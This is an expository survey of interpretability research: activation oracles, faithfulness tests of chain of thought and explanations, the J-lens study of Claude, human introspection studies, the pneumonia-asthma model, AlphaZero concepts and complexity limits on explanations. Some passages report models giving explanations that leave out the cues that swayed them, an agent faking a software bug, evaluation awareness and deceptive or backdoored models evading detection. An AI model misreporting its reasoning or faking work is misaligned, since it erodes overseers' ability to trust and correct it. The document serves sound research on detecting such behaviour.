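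*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes an earlier warning that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. One remedy is to sample several answers and accept one only if most of them agree, though an oracle can repeat the same mistake. A negative answer is also inconclusive, because a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle being able to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction and examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

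*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model built for the purpose believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It asks twice, reversing the two options the second time, and averages the results to remove any preference for the option that comes last. This doesn't show whether the oracle is detecting a belief or the format of the prompt, so the same pairs of cases would be needed to test that.

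## What a model writes about its own reasoning

Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles use a second model to describe the model being studied. Reading what the studied model itself writes takes far less work. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and almost all will explain an answer if asked. Whether such text can be faithful depends partly on when the model writes it.

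### Working written before the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. Reasoning written before an answer, called chain of thought, can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer. Sun treats chain of thought separately from natural language explanations, in which a model gives reasons for its answer in free text.

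Suppose a pupil works out 17 × 24 on paper. She writes 340 for 17 × 20 and 68 for 17 × 4, then adds them to get 408. The written numbers are part of her method, so if someone changed the 68 to 78 before she added, she would get 418. Another pupil says "408" and writes the same two lines only when the teacher asks for his working. His lines may be true, but they played no part in his answer, so they are faithful only if he correctly remembers or infers what he did.

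When a model explains its answer afterwards, its attention can retrieve what its earlier layers computed at any previous token (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). But the model can also make up a plausible explanation from the question and the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did when it claimed to have carried the 1 in 36 + 59.

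Reasoning written before the answer can be unfaithful too, because the model may ignore it. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or putting errors into it. According to Šekrst and Geld, the answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it did not depend on the written steps. But the model might still have used the steps when they were intact. GPT-2 has backup heads that take over when others fail, and a larger model may similarly be able to work out the answer from the question when the written steps are damaged.

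There is also evidence that a model can use its written steps to reach an answer. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to rely on for silent reasoning. The model's performance on school maths problems fell much further when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. The researchers suggest that the model was storing in its written steps what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

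Even written reasoning that the model does use leaves out some of the computation, because the model runs through all its layers to produce each token. Claude Opus 4.5 can complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49 without writing anything in between. Gurnee and colleagues found traces of 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. If the model had written down these three numbers, the text would have accurately reported its intermediate results but not explained how it got from 21 to 42.

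### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known tests of written reasoning add a cue to the prompt that can sway the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. Either the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)", or the user suggested a wrong answer. The cues lowered accuracy on a set of 13 tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned the cue in their reasoning, and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

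In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time.

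Adding a hint is an intervention on the input, so these experiments give good evidence that the hint changed the model's answer. Written reasoning that leaves out the hint misleads readers about how the model reached that answer, even if each step is correct as a statement about the question.

Hint tests have become less useful as models have improved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues write in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that hints seldom mislead newer models, and when a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for it to report. The same problem affects tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning. A model that passes may have become harder to mislead without becoming any more likely to report what influences it. Mayne and colleagues quote the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether reasoning is faithful.

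### Predicting the next answer from an explanation

Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, as it should if it reveals how the model decides. This test doesn't require the model to make a mistake.

For example, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether he has heart disease, and explains its judgement. The researchers then choose a second patient from the same medical dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain. Another language model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will say about this second patient. It guesses once after seeing only the first answer, and once after also reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

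normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanations and 80 per cent with them, the gain is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 33 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative gain means they make predictions less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. They randomly varied whether a model explained itself before or after answering. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalised gains of 11 to 36.5 per cent. The results were similar when the predictors read the models' reasoning text instead of the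 explanations written for users.

Mayne and colleagues classed about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

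The moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, 6 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes. The misleading explanations did not generally seem to conceal prejudice. When the task was to guess a person's income, explanations misled more often if the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Some failures are due to chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8 per cent. The model's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

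A useful explanation might only be a good guess about how any competent model would decide. To check this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer. This table gives the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another family's explanation |
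|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small, since an outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain in each family. The outsider had no access to the other model's computation, so most of the predictive value can't depend on that access. It may well come from a true description of criteria that the models share because they learned from similar text.

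If a model's explanation helps us predict its answers, that is good evidence about which facts in the input the model responds to, but much weaker evidence about the steps it takes in responding to them. For example, Haiku's apparently false explanation that it carried the 1 would lead us to the right answers for other sums. Any two explanations that lead to the same predictions get the same score on Mayne and colleagues' test.

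A faithful explanation can also score zero if the observer would have guessed correctly without it. The test therefore measures how informative an explanation is about a model's behaviour near one example, which is often what a user wants to know. For example, a loan applicant can act on knowing that a higher income would change the decision, regardless of how the network represents income.

### The concepts a model is ready to put into words

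If models have some knowledge of their own processing, it must come from their activations. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the representations that a Claude model can put into words. They found that these representations make up a small part of its activations, and that much of what the model does happens outside them.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for example, is the one that tends to make the model more likely to write "spider", either immediately or later in the text. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the last layer at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts:

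J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at that token or a later one. The model uses the matrix W_U to turn its last layer into a score for every token. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words for each activation.

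Averaging across texts matters because a direction can raise a word's score in one text by chance. Suppose one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three texts, while another raises it by 6 in the first and lowers it by 3 in each of the others. The averages are 3 and 0, so only the first direction counts as making the model generally more likely to output "spider".

When Claude processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

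About 25 of these directions are typically active at any one token in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that can be built from a few such directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain.

That figure doesn't measure how much the J-space affects the model's answers. To find out, the researchers split the model's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately.

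| | Inside the J-space | Outside the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a concept's variance | 6–7% | About 93% |
| Swap puts the new concept among the top five answers when the model names what it is thinking of | 59% | 5% |
| Swap changes the answer to a two-step question as expected | 61% | 28% |

The two-step questions used a separate set of representations, with a J-space share of roughly 10 to 15 per cent. The 28 per cent figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

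A model's answers about a text can depend on an internal representation that its other abilities depend on much less. In one experiment, researchers swapped Claude's internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

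When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers do appear and the model answers "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. The model can therefore give a correct line length without reporting the information that controls its line breaks. If it said it broke a line because it had counted 46 characters, that explanation would probably be wrong even though the number was correct.

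When the researchers removed the ten most active directions across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 lost almost all ability to answer two-step questions. It classified the sentiment of texts, found answers in passages and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and other bookkeeping.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results through global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a few items available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Removing part of the J-space made Sonnet 4.5's descriptions of its own inner life more detached and mechanical. But the removal had the same effect on its descriptions of a person opening an unexpected letter, so the change is not evidence that the self-descriptions reflect something real.

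The link between the J-space and what the model says is partly built in, because the method looks for directions that make the model say things. Its link with silent reasoning is more surprising, and a training experiment on Haiku 4.5 provides further evidence for it. The experiment also suggests that training a model to explain itself differently can change the reasoning it is supposed to explain. The researchers interrupted the model during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on summaries of work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and rose again to 0.22 when they removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection.

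The J-lens is itself a limited account of the model's computation. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense, and the lens finds little in the first third of the layers, either because those layers contain nothing the model could yet put into words or because the method can't read it. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They call tasks that don't need it "automatic", but acknowledge that these only partly match the tasks a person would do automatically.

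### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists faced similar questions about human reports. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain them using general beliefs about why people do things. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason. Turpin and colleagues found much the same in models, which followed the position of the right answers and gave other reasons for their choice.

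Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only read about a situation often gave much the same explanations as the people in it. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by exchanging explanations between models. Their models did somewhat better than the outsiders, but the outsiders' success suggests that in both cases much of an explanation can come from general knowledge about how such decisions are made.

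In choice-blindness experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), people chose which of two faces they found more attractive. On some trials, the researchers secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. As Šekrst and Geld describe, many people failed to notice and explained a choice they had not made. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of choices people had actually made.

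Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Sonnet 4.5, although they did not present it as a version of this experiment. They asked the model to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had not preferred. In 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. Immediately after the prewritten choice, the J-lens showed a strong "BUT", which was much weaker when the reply started with the preferred option. The model seems to have represented a conflict that it left out of its reply.

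Human reports are also based partly on internal evidence. In 2021 Rebouillat and colleagues combined choice blindness with a brain-computer interface and found that people's reports drew on both this evidence and outside feedback. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explained why some reports people give of their own thinking deserve more trust than others. People can often report what they were attending to during a task, such as the numbers they held in mind while doing a sum, but they have to infer why they made a decision. A chess player may correctly report that she considered moving her queen but be wrong about why she decided against it.

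This distinction fits some results from Claude. The J-space plausibly corresponds to what a person is attending to, and the model can report its contents fairly reliably. The line-length experiment shows how a report of information can be correct when the matching explanation would be false. Šekrst and Geld warn against applying Ericsson and Simon's framework directly to NLAs, because a verbalizer interprets a stored activation after the event and took no part in the task.

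The comparison with human introspection also fails for a model's written reasoning, because the text is an input to what the model does next. Fox and colleagues combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy on a task. But writing out the steps can greatly improve a model's answers. This is closer to working on paper than to thinking aloud, so asking a model to stop writing may change the process we wanted it to describe.

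A model can still retrieve its activations from the start of a conversation, whereas a person's working memory fades within seconds. A model could therefore, in principle, report its earlier processing more accurately than a person could, if its training rewarded accurate reports.

Researchers can also check a model's reports in ways that they can't check a person's. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, which can't establish what any one person knew about their own mind. Researchers can give one model the same question with and without a hint as many times as they like, and it won't remember earlier trials as a person would. They can also change the model's activations.

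## A pneumonia model, AlphaZero's chess and the reader's purpose

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers had to decide how much they needed to know about a network before using it on patients, and they chose not to use one.

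### The rule about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares the models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, scored 0.77. On another set, the gap was about 0.02.

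The project also tried a method that produces readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for these patients, but the pattern did exist in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics that care.

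The researchers assumed that the networks had picked up the same pattern because they had learned from the same records. To judge the danger to asthmatics, the doctors needed to know only that the network lowers its estimate of a patient's risk if the patient has asthma. They did not need to know which neurons were responsible. They could have tested this without looking inside the network, by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and comparing the two estimates.

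The researchers also knew several ways to repair this fault, such as retraining the network without asthmatics. They rejected the network because it might have other, unknown faults. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

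Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of records, which covers 14,199 patients, with a newer kind of readable model. It gives each patient a score:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₇(age, cancer) + …

The model has one term for each of 46 features and one for each of ten pairs of features, and a doctor can look at every term as a graph. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. The baseline score of about −2.2 means a 10 per cent risk of death. From that baseline, being over 85 adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14 per cent, while a temperature above 41.5°C alone adds at least 1, which raises it to at least 23 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression.

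The graphs clearly showed the asthma pattern and two similar ones. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients got care sooner. Caruana (2017) later added heart disease to the list in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, and said that the old rule-based system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Nobody had recognised these patterns in the 1990s, even though the project was using a readable model by then. The fear of unknown faults was therefore reasonable, although nobody seems to have checked whether the old network had these ones.

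Caruana also points out that the asthma pattern is a fault only for some purposes. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not use it, but an insurance company predicting its costs should, because asthmatics with pneumonia do die less often under existing care.

Someone could describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this remains possible however good the model and the explanation are. Accurate predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens, and a faithful explanation shows how the model reaches those outputs, but neither shows that the world works the way the model does. In the pneumonia case, the doctors drew on their knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics, which was in neither the model nor the explanation.

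### Four things that "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, thinks that calling a model interpretable or uninterpretable means little until someone specifies the property in question. This applies to the common judgment that the model with 56 graphs is interpretable and a neural network is not. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which concern how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else we can learn from a trained model. He doubts that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than deep networks in every sense.

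| Sense | What it requires | Linear models compared with deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | A linear model with a great many inputs may be harder to work through than a compact network |
| Decomposability | Each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning | Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well, while networks can use raw ones |
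| Algorithmic transparency | We understand the training procedure | Linear models are ahead, because we can prove that training reaches a unique solution |
| Post-hoc interpretability | We can get useful information from the trained model, such as similar past cases | Networks have an advantage for some kinds of information |

Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model that predicts the risk of flu, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Without these inputs, vaccination may raise the predicted risk because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated.

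Caruana and colleagues' second example shows that a model can be interpretable in one of Lipton's senses but not in another. They built a model of the same type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. A doctor can read any one of its graphs, but there are more than 4,000 of them. The researchers therefore sorted the graphs by their effect on a particular patient's score. One patient had a predicted risk of 93 per cent, and the biggest contribution came from 40 previous hospital stays. They showed only the top six graphs for each patient and acknowledged that six could not fully explain the score.

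Researchers have struggled to agree on a definition of interpretability. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, each member of a panel at a 2016 workshop gave a different one. The panellists then seemed to agree that an interpretable model must be simple, but disagreed about whether "simple" meant having few features, making sharp distinctions or being a short program.

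Lipton finds that people ask for interpretability when the score a model is trained to improve differs from what they want. The pneumonia models learned to predict who would die under existing care, but the doctors wanted to know who would die if sent home. Higher accuracy on the same records would not have solved this problem and might have made it worse.

### Interpretability as a means to something else

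If the trouble is a mismatch between training and our aims, it may be better to work on the aims directly, as Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report*, Volume 6, February 2022). She finds the concept of interpretability unclear and hard to put into practice, and points out that people mostly want it as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy. She recommends focusing on those goals and using whatever tools achieve them.

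*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) credits her with another distinction, between explaining what caused a decision and justifying it. "The model gave this patient a low risk because she has asthma" may be a good causal explanation, but it doesn't justify sending the patient home.

An interpretable model can also fail to achieve the goal. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) gives fairness as an example. A lender might remove race from its model and know exactly how the model uses every remaining feature. But those features may carry information about race in complicated combinations, so this knowledge isn't enough to certify that the model is fair.

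The strongest argument for interpretability concerns goals that nobody has turned into a test. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, note that a fairness test can only measure attributes that someone has thought of. They cite an investigation of automated hiring, which found that a hospital accepted only candidates with programming experience for a job typing patient data into a computer. Another employer's system rejected applicants for a clerk's position if they did not mention floor-buffing. No standard test would include floor-buffing, but someone who could see what influenced the decisions might notice it.

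Krishnan could accept explanations as one tool for finding such faults. Her argument shows that we should judge an explanation by whether it helps us find them, and compare it with other tools for doing so. In the asthma case, changing that one entry in a patient's record would have been easier than explaining the network.

### Subway maps and idealizations

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also starts from the people who use a model, but he still thinks explanations should aim at understanding. He doesn't require everything in an explanation to be true. He compares a simplified model of a network to a subway map, which changes the distances between stations but must show the right lines, stations and intersections. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for a representation that departs from the truth only in ways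 that don't matter for its purpose.

A simplified model of a network should therefore match the network closely enough, come with clear information about its limits, and be comprehensible to its intended users, so that a doctor or parole officer doesn't have to become a computer scientist to understand it. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, applies a similar view to medicine. He considers a model's opacity a problem if it threatens either of two purposes: ensuring that the model works for new patients, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

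Páez relaxes the requirement of truth because he thinks a true causal explanation of a network's decision is impossible in principle. He argues that nobody can trace the decision to particular causal paths among the millions of interdependent values in the hidden layers. His claim now looks too strong, since Lindsey and colleagues' account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin may well be true, though it is incomplete.

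The subway map doesn't show that falsehood is needed either. Passengers know that it isn't to scale, so they don't use it to judge distances. They use it to see where to change trains, which it shows correctly. The map is incomplete but not incorrect by the definitions in Sarkar's *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022).

Other accounts are useful even though they are false. Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that take up no space. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Will Fleisher defends simple models that imitate a network's decisions by comparing them to idealized models in science. Critics object that the simple models only offer rationalizations, because they reach their decisions differently from the network. Fleisher replies that idealized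 models in science also misrepresent what they describe, and scientists still gain understanding from them.

Emily Sullivan makes a related comparison, but she treats the network itself as the idealized model, representing some part of the world. Oh and Jin report her view that a network can suggest how a phenomenon might come about, even if the network works quite differently from the phenomenon. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) finds no consensus among philosophers on whether an account has to be true throughout, only in part, or not at all to provide understanding.

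The comparison with physics works when we know which falsehoods are harmless. Physicists know that the size of molecules matters at high pressure, so they use a different model there. We rarely know which falsehoods are harmless in an account of a network. Suppose a few rules match almost all of the pneumonia network's estimates. If few patients have asthma, the rules could leave it out and still match almost as well. They would be true enough for a hospital that wants to predict how many patients will die, but they would hide the fault that mattered most to the doctors.

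### Excluding a fault that nobody has thought of

One true statement about the network would have answered the pneumonia researchers' question about asthma. But they also wanted to know whether the network had any other dangerous pattern, which required an account of everything that could substantially change a patient's estimated risk. Even a long, accurate list of the patterns they had checked would not have been enough.

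Such an account could leave out some of the weights if the researchers showed that the omissions never changed a patient's estimate by more than one percentage point. This limit would have to hold for every kind of patient, because an average could hide a large error for a small group such as pregnant women. Whether a short account can be this complete is partly a mathematical question. A clinical trial might have revealed the faults without any account, but only after they had harmed some patients.

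Readers of a complete account can still miss a fault. The 56 graphs show everything that the newer pneumonia model uses, but Caruana and colleagues still only suspect that the pattern for chest pain comes from faster treatment. They were also puzzled by the graph for heart rate, which showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The records contained no heart rates in this range because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero, so the model had no data to learn from there. The researchers could not have discovered this from the graph alone.

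The project could avoid the problem by choosing a readable model. Cynthia Rudin recommends this for all high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objected to Nautilus that a complex model could have many explanations: "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" The thousands of accounts later found to fit one small XOR network support her objection. Madsen and colleagues reply that many companies lack the expertise to build competitive readable models, and that models sold as readable often have unreadable parts.

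### Chess concepts without names

Features such as asthma, age and temperature already have names that doctors understand. A network may also rely on distinctions that nobody has a word for. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack.

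Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers chose positions in which it clearly ranked one continuation above another. They then looked for a direction in its activations that was consistently stronger along the higher-ranked continuation, and treated it as a candidate concept.

The next test was whether a concept could be taught, and most candidates failed it. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play the relevant moves and trained it on positions that expressed the concept strongly. They kept the concept only if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that could be built as easily from activations on human games as on AlphaZero's own games, since people might already know those concepts.

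Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. Next, they studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations for those positions. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or definitions. These are the shares of positions in which each player chose AlphaZero's move:

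| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only about a dozen positions at each stage, so the fourth player's gain amounts to about one position. The study also had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's unusual style, or from a second set of positions that happened to be easier.

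The scores show that the players chose AlphaZero's moves more often, but they could have done so without using its concept. For instance, a player might have learned from the examples only to look harder at quiet moves. Páez describes how a student can learn the rules of logic from worked examples and gradually stop needing the examples. But a logic textbook also states the rules, so the student can check what she has learned. The grandmasters had no statement of AlphaZero's concept to check against. A set of example positions isn't by itself an account of AlphaZero, because it contains no claim about how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

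Oh and Jin's gap between the model and the world is much easier to close in chess than in medicine, because players can test a new idea in as many games as they like without harming anyone.

### New words for machine concepts

A concept that people can learn from examples could also have a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 position paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack, and for human concepts that we want machines to learn. They argue that existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

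To try out the idea, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another let them get more varied answers. These results show that a model can learn a new word for something people already understand. An account of the model would need people to learn new words for things in the model that they don't yet understand, and the results don't show that people can do this.

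In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words in ordinary English. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms. These words affect the model in the same way as the new word, but a person would see no connection between them, so an explanation can pass the test without teaching a human reader anything.

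An account that uses new concepts is still readable if its readers can learn them. Chess players who learn "zugzwang", the word for a position in which any move makes things worse, can follow much shorter explanations of an endgame. To test whether people have learned a machine concept, and not just a label for a direction in the network's activation space, we could ask several of them to apply its name to new cases. Their answers should agree with one another and with the network's activations, and they should be able to predict the effect of changing those activations.

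How readable an account is also depends on how much time its readers have. Páez complains that none of the methods in a large survey had been tested for how long people take to understand them. A doctor in an emergency department can't spend weeks on a new concept the way a chess professional might.

### Full accounts or useful ones

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have argued about whether to aim for complete accounts. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In March 2025, the team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it cut back its work on the autoencoders. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommended starting with a problem that matters for safety, trying the simplest method first, and measuring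 progress on tasks. On this view, a partial account is good enough if it helps with the task.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defended the larger goal in the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that two explanations of a model, only one of which involves scheming, may predict the same behaviour in every test we can run. We would then have to understand the model's mechanism to tell them apart. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center also supported the goal of full understanding with *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny networks.

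Nanda's team is right that an account should be tested on a task, because researchers have too often accepted accounts that merely looked convincing. But people have to choose the tasks, and they can't design one to test for a fault that nobody has thought of. Nanda largely accepts this limit. In another 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he doubts that interpretability can give high confidence that a powerful model is honest, and recommends combining it with other imperfect safeguards.

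Achieving Gao's goal would meet the pneumonia researchers' need, but it is a long way off. Those researchers could switch to a readable model and give up some accuracy. Developers of language models have no such alternative yet, since Gao's sparse transformers take far too much compute to replace ordinary models.

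## Proofs that short accounts must fail somewhere

Several mathematical results seem to show that an account complete enough to rule out unknown faults, as the pneumonia researchers wanted, would be too long to read. The results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that no faithful short account exists, that nobody could find one in a reasonable time, and that nobody could check one. These claims are different because a network might have a short account that nobody will ever find, or one that researchers can find but can't check.

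### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function g, with the same kinds of input and output, that approximates f and that people can interpret. Rao measures the simplicity of g by its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation counts as simple enough if K(g) is at most a chosen limit k.

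According to the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. To prove this, suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller.

The theorem holds for every network because it follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, so we can learn little from it about how much a shorter account must differ from the network. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input and outputs "yes" whenever the first bit is 1, with one arbitrary exception. A program that includes the exception is roughly 20 bits longer than one that ignores it, and the shorter program is wrong on one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. This error is harmless if that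 input never occurs, but serious if the input triggers a backdoor.

The theorem also doesn't show that K(f) is large for any particular network. Rao proves that a perfect explanation needs exactly K(f) bits, so a simple function has a short perfect explanation. The number of weights is a poor guide to K(f). Nanda and colleagues' network had over 200,000 weights, but it was trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which a one-line program can do.

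### How many functions a short text can describe

Most functions have no short description, because there are too few short descriptions for them all. There is one program of 0 bits, two of 1 bit and four of 2 bits, for a total of seven. In general, there are 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits, and each computes at most one function. Two binary inputs can take four combinations of values, so there are 16 possible yes/no functions of them. At least nine of these need a program longer than 2 bits.

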